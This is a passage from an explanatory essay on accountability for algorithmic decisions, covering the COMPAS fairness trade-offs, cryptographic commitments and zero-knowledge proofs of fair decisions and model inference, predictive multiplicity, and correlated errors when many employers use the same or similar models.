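| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 30/40 = 75% | 12/28 = 43% | 12/16 = 75% |

Group B has 80 people with no new arrest, so a false positive rate of 20 percent produces 16 wrong flags, which is more than the number of correct ones. A flagged person in Group B is therefore much less likely to be rearrested than a flagged person in Group A. To make flags equally accurate in both groups, the tool could wrongly flag only four people in Group B, but then a person with no new arrest would be four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

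Chouldechova expresses the relation in an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate, p, is the share of the group arrested again, and the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people arrested again. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

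Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. These scores can meet all the corresponding standards at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of experts would not remove the conflict.

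In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation implies that a version of COMPAS with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Chouldechova also shows that if judges added a year to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk, then among defendants with no future arrest, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants.

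So both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica measured what matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, which is his chance of being rated high risk anyway. Northpointe measured what matters to an official reading a rating, which is how likely a defendant with that rating is to reoffend. There is no mathematical way to choose between these measures, and a county that adopts the tool has in effect chosen Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, whether or not anyone there debated it.

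### Does the conflict depend on the data?

ProPublica made a mistake with a cut-off date when assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

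A deeper problem is that the base rates count arrests, not crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use this to challenge the common view that fairer scores must reduce public safety. That view relies on measuring accuracy against arrests. If policing makes arrest a worse guide to crime for Black people, then a correction that predicts arrests less well may predict crimes no worse, or even better. They also say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If the true rates were equal, the two standards would no longer necessarily conflict. But, as they acknowledge, reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so nobody could check whether a tool met both.

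Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, find another way to meet both standards by treating the base rates as something an institution can change. In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule partly according to what will happen if the software flags them. The designer first randomly changes some classifications until the error rates match, then adjusts the penalties until both groups break the rule equally often, so that both standards hold. However, two people with the same classification may then face different penalties because they belong to different groups. That may be tolerable when fines rise with income, but a court could hardly set longer sentences for one race, and Penn and Patty do not recommend it either. Their result supports examining more than the classifier, since no test of the classifier would reveal the unequal penalties.

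### Who answers for the rest of the decision?

Accountability suffers when scrutiny covers only the model, because the developer can answer every question about the score while the defendant still gets no justification for her detention.

One part the model leaves out is the choice of which scores count as higher risk. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium scores as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low ones. Some critics thought that only scores of 8 or more should count. ProPublica found that with that cut-off, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. A defendant who scores 6 has good reason to ask which cut-off the court used and why. The developer can reply that it supplies labels and does not detain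 anyone, and the judge can reply that she did not draw the line between low and medium.

The judge is still legally responsible for the detention. But she may be unable to say how her departures from the tool's scores affect different groups, since no single case would show it. A developer that tested only the scores has no reason to collect that information.

Responsibility is weakest for effects that appear later. Selbst and colleagues note that there are at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, retribution and preventing a dangerous person from reoffending. A score for dangerousness may lead judges to give that last reason more weight because it comes with a number. A county may also adopt a tool to release more people, then elect a government that uses it to keep them in jail. These effects are hypothetical, but an accuracy test completed before the tool went into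 use could not detect them.

### Is a precise definition easier to challenge?

Defenders of formal models can reasonably reply that all judges leave things out, just as all models do, and that a precise definition at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) argues that a standard such as "the best interests of the child" leaves important choices to officials whose reasoning few people ever see. To build a model, someone has to state what it will predict and what counts as high risk, and the public can then dispute those choices. The paper gives the example of pretrial risk. At a bail hearing, the law is concerned with defendants who might flee or commit violence, but some tools predict any missed court date, including one missed for lack of transport. A defence lawyer can point to this difference once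 the tool's definition is written down. It would be much harder to show that a judge had confused the two in their own mind.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can make discrimination easier to prove. An employer accused of discrimination may lie about his reasons or not know them. With software, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes, and can look up which outcome the developer told the software to predict. Records can also show where a person overrode the software. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this is possible only if the law makes firms keep the data and the software and open them to examination.

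Selbst and colleagues accept much of this. They concede that including every person and institution around a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they ask designers to put at least one social element inside the boundary alongside the technical ones. They also accept formulas, as long as the value judgments behind them stay visible. They would have designers go through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They also want designers to run pilot studies to see whether judges follow the tool, and to state the limits of any claim to fairness.

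For contestability, they suggest an interpretable model and a formal process in which a defence lawyer can dispute the result before the judge, citing errors in the data or the client's particular situation. This would help a defendant with a wrong record or an unusual case, but not one who objects to the cut-off or to the choice of predictive parity, because one judge in one case cannot change either for the county. A visible definition is easier to challenge, as Abebe and colleagues say, but a challenge achieves little unless someone with the power to change the definition hears it.

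The remedies also depend on designers' goodwill and skill. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2020) criticises earlier work, including that of Selbst and colleagues, for dwelling on the failures of naive modelling and giving little guidance on how to do better. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of guides and software for ethical AI, found that many leave users to add the social context themselves. The toolkits seem to be meant mainly for technical staff, who may have no training in how to do this.

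The framework may also be too broad to help a reviewer decide which omissions to worry about. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the five traps to several other branches of AI research and concluded that all of them were liable to fall into the formalism trap.

In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) try to make that distinction. They consider abstraction necessary in any large organisation, because a caseworker and a data scientist cannot each know everything the other knows, and they use "misabstraction" only for leaving out something that matters. They also divide the algorithm's surroundings into operational, organisational and institutional frames, which makes it easier to say who should have dealt with an omission. A caseworker's power to correct a wrong output, a complaints channel and a law under which a person can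 sue are different remedies.

They applied the scheme to the tender for a system that recommends jobs to users of a public employment service, and traced how omissions in the requirements led to problems in other frames. Examining a tender is useful because the agency can still change the requirements before anyone builds the system. But they examined only a document, so we cannot conclude from this exercise whether agencies that use the scheme make decisions that people can challenge more easily.

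## Is publishing the code enough, and what can be proved without it?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code, the text that programmers write, is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision was fair. People who distrust a score often ask to see the code, but even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Disclosure is often unnecessary because a decision maker can prove some facts about a secret program without revealing it.

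### What readers miss in published code

Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming mistake in open-source software. Anyone could read the code, yet the mistake went unnoticed for two years, and commercial tools designed to find such mistakes missed it too. Deliberate tricks are even harder to spot. Kroll and colleagues mention annual contests in which programmers write code that miscounts votes or skims money from transactions but looks harmless to other programmers.

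A tester learns more by running the program, but she can usually try only a fraction of the possible inputs. She can try every input to the invented credit score, S = 500 + 10h − 2d. If history (h) runs from 0 to 60 years and debt (d) from 0 to 100 percent of income, both in whole numbers, there are 61 × 101 = 6,161 combinations. But a score with 20 inputs that each take 10 values has 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

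Code reveals even less when a computer has learned the rule from data. The program then contains instructions for learning, such as "find the weights that best predict past defaults", and the weights are stored in a separate file. If the lender had found its +10 and −2 this way, neither number would appear in its published code. The lender would have to disclose the learned model as well.

### Four limits of transparency

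Kroll and colleagues name four limits of transparency, starting with legitimate secrecy. A tax authority has reason not to publish the signs of evasion it looks for, and lenders have trade secrets. To check a published rule against real decisions, outsiders would need applicants' financial or medical records, which the law often protects.

Programmers also seldom build systems for outsiders to check. A log of what the program did helps only if someone decided beforehand to record the right events, and a person with access to the log can rewrite it. A program may also behave differently when other software it relies on is updated, so a reviewer who has only its code may reach the wrong conclusion.

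Full disclosure of a program is not enough to verify decisions that depend on random numbers. Suppose an agency draws random numbers to decide whom to inspect. Running the published program again produces new numbers and a new list, so nobody can confirm the old one. An official could also run the program a thousand times and keep the list that spares his friends, and that list would look as valid as any other.

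Rules also change. Engineers regularly adjust search rankings and spam filters, and some learning systems update after every decision. An applicant who was refused in March and receives the code in June may be reading a different rule from the one used in her case.

Even if the lender publishes a fixed rule that it approves scores of 480 or more, she can't tell from the rule alone whether the lender followed it in her case.

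### Would people game a published score?

One argument for secrecy is that people who know a rule can game it by changing what it measures without changing what the decision maker cares about. Kroll and colleagues point out that borrowers who know which proxies a lender uses to estimate default risk have reason to alter them whenever this costs less than the better loan terms are worth. The score then predicts risk less accurately.

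In the invented case, the applicant with four years of history and debt of 45 percent would pass if her debt were 30 percent. She could repay a third of what she owes, which would make her a safer borrower. Or she could borrow that amount from her brother to pay off a credit card. If the credit bureau does not record family loans, her score would rise from 450 to 480 even though she owes as much as before.

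The risk of gaming is a reason for secrecy, but it is also a reason to let people challenge the score. The brother's loan improves the score because the formula uses recorded debt as a proxy for all debt. For the same reason, an honest applicant who happens to owe money to a relative gets a better score than one who owes the same amount to a recorded lender. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that weak proxies, such as standardised tests as a measure of learning, invite more gaming than close ones, such as annual income as a measure of creditworthiness. If a lender has good reason to fear gaming, its score may therefore be of doubtful validity. This isn't always so, since a pattern in tax returns can be an excellent sign of evasion until evaders learn about it and change what they file.

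It is less clear how much gaming goes on. Companies that run search engines and spam filters keep changing their rules because people exploit them, and Volkswagen programmed its engines to defeat an official emissions test. In those cases, those gaming the rules were often businesses with a lot of money at stake. For consumer credit, Kroll and colleagues reason from incentives and give no figures. Their tax example is also weaker than it looks, because the *USA Today* article they cite had already described which features of a return trigger an audit.

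A lender that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should therefore have to say which inputs it fears applicants could manipulate. Nobody can quickly add ten years to a credit history, so publishing the weight on its length, h, carries little risk. Random checks also offer some defence without secrecy. If a tax authority picks some returns at random, even a cheat who knows all the warning signs may face an audit.

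### A rule fixed in advance

The technical part of *Accountable Algorithms* begins with a modest goal, procedural regularity. The decision maker must apply one fixed rule to everyone, and must record that rule before knowing whom it will affect, so that it cannot easily target anyone. A reviewer with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any random numbers the rule needs. The article traces the idea to American due process and cites an 1894 Supreme Court case, which found that a woman had received due process because general laws, rather than laws made for her alone, had determined her rights.

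Software verification helps show that a program matches a written rule. Engineers prove mathematically that a statement holds for every input, rather than testing inputs one at a time. For the lender, the statement could be "for all h and d, the program returns 500 + 10h − 2d". The program in which someone typed 3 instead of 2 has no such proof, so trying to prove the statement would expose the error. Airbus has used verification for aircraft software, and researchers have verified the core of an operating system.

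Full verification takes a lot of work, and it shows only that the program matches its specification. If the specification penalises newcomers to a country, the verified program will too. It also doesn't show an applicant that the lender ran the verified program on her data, since the lender could keep a second program for people it dislikes. Two cryptographic tools address this last problem.

### Sealing the rule

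A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender writes its rule in a file, m, and picks a long random number, r, called the opening key. It then computes

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The lender publishes c, perhaps in a newspaper, and keeps m and r to itself. If a court later orders the lender to reveal them, anyone who sees them can recompute H(m, r) and compare the result with the published string.

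Commitments are binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same c, so the lender cannot switch rules after a complaint. Commitments are also hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the rule. Hiding depends on the key. If the lender published the hash of "debt = 45" without a key, anyone could hash "debt = 0" through "debt = 100" and see which matched.

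A lender could still commit to gibberish or destroy the key. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court might assume the missing file would have hurt the lender's case, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

### Proving a refusal without showing the formula

To prove that it followed its rule, the lender makes three commitments.

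| Commitment | Contents | When the lender makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the policy | S = 500 + 10h − 2d; approve at 480 or more | Before it takes applications |
| B, the input | h = 4, d = 45 | When it scores the applicant |
| C, the outcome | Score 450, refusal | When it decides |

The lender then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the policy in A, applied to the input in B, gives the outcome in C. The proof convinces people that this is true without revealing anything else, and anyone can check it without opening A, B or C. If the lender uses the same A for every applicant, people can also see that it applied one policy to all of them.

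A simpler case, with a public formula and secret data, shows how such a proof is possible. It uses another type of commitment, called a Pedersen commitment:

Com(x, r) = gˣ × kʳ

Here g and k are public numbers, and all the arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime, so that nobody can feasibly work back from the result to x. Multiplying two of these commitments adds their contents. The lender publishes Com(4, r₁) for her history and Com(45, r₂) for her debt. Anyone can then compute

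g⁵⁰⁰ × Com(4, r₁)¹⁰ ÷ Com(45, r₂)² = Com(500 + 40 − 90, 10r₁ − 2r₂)

which is a commitment to 450. The lender announces the score and the combined key, 10r₁ − 2r₂, and everyone can confirm that they fit. An observer learns what the score itself implies, that 10h − 2d = −50, but cannot tell which history and debt produced it. The lender could not have announced 440, because no key it can find would fit.

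When the formula is secret too, the lender needs more elaborate methods. It writes each step of the calculation as equations between hidden numbers, and the checker tests these equations with random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

Whether a proof exposes a programming mistake depends on what A contains. In the earlier example, the applicant's debt was really 28 percent and the programmer typed 3 instead of 2, so the announced rule gives her 484 but the software returns 456. If A contains the announced rule, the lender cannot produce a valid proof for 456, which exposes the mistake. If A contains the faulty software, the proof succeeds, because the software did return 456. Somebody with the power to open A, such as a court or a regulator, still has to compare the code with the announced rule.

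Proofs can cover more than consistency. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender proving that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were different.

### A lottery that nobody could check

Their main case is the Diversity Visa Lottery. As they described it in 2017, the lottery granted 50,000 American permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The State Department sorted applicants into six regional groups and put each group in random order. It then accepted people from the top of each list, using a formula to decide how many to take from each region. Winners still had to pass eligibility checks.

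The statute was public, but some applicants still suspected the government of favouring particular people, and winners risked reprisals at home from those who believed they had secretly worked for the United States. Programming errors and lax management also caused the lottery for 2012 to report wrong results at first. Nobody could check a draw by repeating it, because the software took random numbers from the computer's operating system and produced a different order each time. Publishing the list of applicants would have violated their privacy.

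Kroll and colleagues would start with a seed, a number from which a program calculates all the random-looking numbers it needs. The same seed always gives the same order, so an auditor can repeat the draw. But the department must not be able to choose the seed. Suppose the seed has only one digit. The department commits to 7, a charity announces 4, and a public drawing of balls produces 9. The seed is the last digit of their sum, 20, which is 0. If at least one of the three numbers is random and independent of the others, the seed is random too. Without the commitment, the department could wait for the other two numbers and then name whichever digit made its favourites win.

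An employee of the association behind the American "Hot Lotto" game was convicted of such fraud after installing software on the system that controlled the draw and using it to buy winning tickets.

The department would also publish a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, long before the draw. It would then commit to the applications and publish a zero-knowledge proof that the software, run on those applications and that seed, gave the announced result. An applicant could check the draw without learning who else had applied.

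Even with these safeguards, the department could cheat by adding invented entries to the list. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region compete for 100 places and the department secretly adds 250 invented entries. On average, the invented entries win 20 places, which a corrupt official can give to anyone he likes. The proof remains valid because the software did process the list it received. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to research on secure voting for ways to show that a list contains no extra entries.

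### What a valid proof leaves open

The lender's data present the same difficulty. Its proof for the score of 450 is valid whether or not the applicant's debt is 45 percent. If the credit bureau still lists the car loan that she has paid off, the proof shows only that the lender processed a false figure correctly. The proof might even harm her case, because an official could treat it as a full answer to her complaint, much as an agent told a Universal Credit claimant that her calculation was correct. The lender should therefore give her the opening key to B so that she can read her own data, since keeping them from the public doesn't require keeping them from her.

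A proof also does not show that the rule is valid, lawful or wise. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. For example, the developer of the hospital software that predicted medical costs instead of medical need could have proved that it applied one model to every patient and that race was not an input. The software would still have passed over sicker Black patients.

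A decision maker can also prove statistics about its results. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of fair-lending statistics and tests them on 409,905 American mortgage records from 2022, with a simple model that uses income, loan amount and two debt ratios. Such proofs could give a regulator evidence about how a lender treats different groups without revealing anyone's file. But someone must first choose the statistic. Reasonable standards of fairness can conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, so a lender could choose a standard it already meets and base its proof on that.

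The proof also covers only what the software did. If a loan officer overrides the score, or a judge follows it for some defendants and not others, the commitments do not record why.

### How practical were these proofs by 2026?

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, few people had tried to produce such proofs for machine-learning models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the work from June 2017 to August 2025 and divides it into proofs of training, testing and inference. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) identifies inference, or running a trained model on new data, as the most thoroughly explored of these uses.

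Large language models are among the most demanding cases because each answer takes so much computation. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system for proving the output of such models without revealing their parameters, the learned numbers inside them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that this system proves a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), using different proving software, needed 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 for a larger one, on inputs of only 16 tokens, or word fragments. For a model with seven billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a proof with zkLLM, a system from 2024, but only 2.4 seconds to check it.

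Much faster systems followed in November 2026. Solberg's Sable proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about six cents. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as to compute it. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. A lender with many customers therefore could not use Sable for a model it wanted to protect.

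Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

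Credit scoring needs far less computation. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, two of whom work at the bank JPMorgan, ran the closest test in *ZKBoost* (2026). They studied XGBoost, a method popular in finance that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their proof shows that a secret model came from running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset. This addresses a weakness of code disclosure, since a learning system's code does not contain the rule it learns.

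The protocol takes the finished trees and checks that every split in them was the best one available, because repeating the whole training inside a proof would be too slow. For 100 trees and about 30,000 records of credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast network and 38 on a slower one, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. The adapted version of XGBoost matched the accuracy of the standard one to within 1 percent. A lender would have to use the adapted version for its real decisions, because the proof does not cover the standard one.

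Melissaris and colleagues also found security gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference. Proof systems use a limited range of whole numbers that wraps around at the top, like the hours on a clock, so a dishonest lender could make a number wrap around and pass off a poor branching as the best one. The researchers added checks to prevent this. Their protocol still requires the checker to take part while the lender produces the proof, so it suits a banking supervisor better than the general public. Proving a single decision should be much quicker than proving the training, because 100 trees with five levels each require only 500 comparisons per applicant.

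Commercial use had barely started. The noze company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the firm Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and labelled its own speed figures as alpha results. FlashProve was a prototype. The two lending studies ran research code on existing data, and neither gave a proof to any applicant a lender had refused. By late 2026, speed was no longer the main obstacle for a model the size of those used in credit scoring. A lender would still have to redesign its software, publish its commitments and find somebody to check the proofs.

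### The case for publishing anyway

Citron and Pasquale called the transparency of scoring systems essential, and their position is strongest for public bodies. In Citron's Colorado case, where programmers had mistranslated the benefits rules, a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that the state applied the same mistaken rules to everyone. But a welfare lawyer with access to the coded rules could have compared them with the statute and found the mistakes.

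Public bodies also have weaker reasons for secrecy when they decide who qualifies for something. A claimant who works two more hours a week to meet a published condition is doing what the condition exists to encourage, not gaming the rule.

People who rely on proofs also have to trust experts. Kroll and colleagues concede that courts are poorly equipped to evaluate software and would first have to establish that the new tools are reliable, which took years for DNA tests. A claimant can show a written rule to an advice worker but must take a cryptographer's word that a valid proof means anything. Heartbleed weakens this argument, since published code may go unread or readers may miss the error. Still, Kroll and colleagues themselves hold that testers find more when they can see the code.

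The two sides disagree less than the phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient" suggests. Kroll and colleagues mean their tools to be used alongside transparency, and they accept that a decision maker may have to publish its code where it can. They also share Citron's worry about programmers who fill gaps in the law, and they want agencies to publish guidance for software developers. The disagreement is about enforcement, such as choosing whom to audit or search. The state has good reason to hide those criteria from the people it is trying to catch, and a commitment that a court can open is better than an assurance alone.

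A public agency that decides who gets a benefit should publish its rule and code and also commit to them in advance. Publication lets people argue that the rule is wrong, but only the commitment and a proof can show a claimant that the agency applied the rule to her.

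## Would another equally accurate model have decided otherwise?

A lender can prove that it applied one fixed rule to every applicant, but the proof does not show why the lender chose that rule. Another rule may predict just as well and give some applicants the opposite answer. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the lender's statisticians could also have produced this formula, with the same cut-off of 480:

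S' = 500 + 20h − 2.2d

The applicant with four years of history and debt of 45 percent scored 450 under the lender's own formula, S = 500 + 10h − 2d. Under the alternative formula, S', she scores 500 + 80 − 99 = 481 and gets the loan. Suppose also that the two formulas are equally accurate, meaning that they misjudge the same number of people across the population.

In this example, S' approves nearly everyone S approves, and many others as well. Among those others, S wrongly rejects the people who would repay, and S' wrongly approves the people who would default. If the two formulas make the same number of mistakes, about half of these others would repay. The data are very little help in judging whether the applicant is a good risk, so her result depends on which formula is used.

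The lender might still prefer S, because a default usually costs more than a good loan earns. That would be a real reason, but it is about the cost of different errors rather than accuracy, and the lender would have to defend it just as it would its cut-off.

The applicant cannot see any of this. Her debt figure is correct, the software follows the announced rule, and the lender may even publish its formula and error rate, but none of this would show her S', which the lender may never have built. To find S', she would need data on past borrowers and someone who could use it to look for other equally accurate formulas.

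### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of the problem. Both start with the most accurate model of a given type and a tolerance, ε, such as one percentage point. The competing models are all those of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher.

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different outcome from at least one competing model.
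- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose outcome would change if the decision maker switched to a single competing model.

Their example, adapted here to loan decisions, has 100 borrowers in four groups of 25. The models are given only two yes-or-no facts about each borrower.

| Group of 25 | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact applies | Default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
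| Only the second applies | Repay | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the first applies | Repay | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Both apply | Default | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is wrong about exactly one group, so all four have an error rate of 25 percent. Switching from any model to any other changes the outcome for 50 people, which makes the discrepancy 50 percent. The ambiguity is 100 percent, because every borrower would get a different answer from at least one of the other models.

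Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on discrepancy. When two models answer yes or no and disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong about her. The share of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the best model's error rate plus ε. In the table, that limit is 50 percent. This objection can therefore apply to only a few people when a score is rarely wrong, but it can apply to many when the score predicts crime, because such predictions are often wrong.

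### How often do good models disagree?

Marx and colleagues studied eight American datasets on rearrest and missed court dates. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, their best model misjudged 32.7 percent of defendants. They compared it with models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. One of these competing models changed 17 percent of the predictions, and 44 percent of defendants got a different prediction from at least one of them. Across the eight datasets, that second share ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

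For violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9 percent among African-American defendants but 37.2 percent among white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures to models that output a probability. In its rearrest data, ambiguity was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people. The most exposed group evidently depends on the data and on how researchers measure performance.

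Ambiguity is a worst-case count, because it includes a person if even one model among thousands decides their case differently. A figure of 44 percent does not mean that the models were evenly split on 44 percent of defendants. But a limited search for such models can miss most of these cases. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with standard software, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent on the same COMPAS data. A developer could therefore honestly report a low figure because it had not searched thoroughly.

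A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found much less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 models of similar accuracy and fairness and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models weighted the inputs quite differently, yet two models picked at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of the people, and most of the disputed cases were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that they may have limited the range of models by requiring each one to have similar error rates across groups and to lower prisoners' scores when they made progress.

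Small choices can still change individual scores substantially. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predicted diagnoses depended on the random seed, the number used to start a model's training. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two models to predict admission to a selective American university, one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models performed about equally well but put 73.2 percent of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

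The researchers then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is encouraging, but the margin of error includes a rise of about one point, which would matter to applicants because only about 4 percent of this group got in. The officers also read essays and had no cut-off to apply. If a lender refuses everyone below 480, the choice of model decides the outcome for any applicant whom the models place on opposite sides of that line.

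### Is the refusal arbitrary?

The lender justifies using S by its accuracy, but S' is equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to choose S over S'. Whether the applicant is refused depends on that choice. On this argument, the lender has no good reason to refuse her in particular, even though it has a good reason to use some formula.

People who accept the argument disagree about what is owed to someone whose outcome depends on which model is used. Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside a model's error rate. They think the people affected should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest the result.

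A decision maker could also consult several models and give the person the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, which they describe as a built-in appeal. This wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0 percent for models chosen for accuracy alone. But it missed 31.1 percent of those who did return, up from 17.0 percent. The case for that trade is strong when the state is deciding whether to keep someone locked up, but weaker for loans, because a lender that consulted enough models would approve many people who default.

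*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues instead for a lottery, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's view that when several people have a claim to something scarce, fairness requires giving each of them a chance. If the lender tossed a coin to choose between S and S' for every application, the applicant would have an even chance of a loan, and the expected number of mistakes would stay the same.

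The usual reply is that any rule has to draw a line somewhere, and somebody will always fall just short of it. Singh and Castillo's results support this, since most of their disputed cases were near the line. S also treats everyone with the same history and debt alike, unlike a coin toss.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, go further and argue that a single arbitrary decision by a lender or employer wrongs nobody. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on one: a decision procedure is arbitrary if it serves the decision maker's own aims badly. A lender that uses a poor formula loses money, but an applicant has no right to demand that it pursue profit efficiently. They make exceptions where an employer has promised to use certain criteria, and for criminal justice, where people have a separate claim to accuracy.

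This seems right about one private lender among many. It is much less convincing for a welfare office, which has no profits to pursue and has to decide whether a claimant meets conditions set by law. If the office's model rejects her claim and an equally accurate model would have approved it, she can reasonably say that the office has not established that she fails the conditions.

Even there, the objection cannot be enough to overturn a decision, because everyone in the table of 100 borrowers could raise it, including those who would default. It makes more sense as a reason to look closer. When good models disagree about a person, the official has probably learned all they can from the data on file and should ask for other evidence, such as bank statements.

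### When every lender uses the same model

Creel and Hellman think the moral position changes when many organisations use the same model. If ten lenders all use S, the applicant is refused ten times for the same reason. If each lender tossed its own coin to choose between S and S', the chance that all ten would refuse her would be 1 in 1,024. They recommend such random selection among good models so that no one person bears all the errors. They warn that breaking up a dominant supplier may not be enough, because rival firms often train their models on the same data.

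The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Companies shared 42 of its models. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4 percent for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, it would have rejected about 0.02 percent for all ten.

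Some of that gap may be legitimate, since good judges should also agree about a weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms. But Kline's team had made the résumés about equally appealing, so the firms had few weak candidates to agree about. The pymetrics data are also somewhat reassuring, because when the company ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions to have a 99.9 percent chance of passing at least once, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

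Language models may make the problem worse, because models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have left out 0.3 percent. We would expect some agreement, since the firms were all filling the same job. But in a separate test with multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and the more accurate models had more errors in common.

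*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model chose which of two invented candidates to call back. Post-training made the models better at picking the more qualified candidate, but it also raised the share of candidates whom all ten rejected, from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. That share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because post-training made the models less favourable to older applicants. A second opinion from another language model may therefore be of little use to a rejected applicant.

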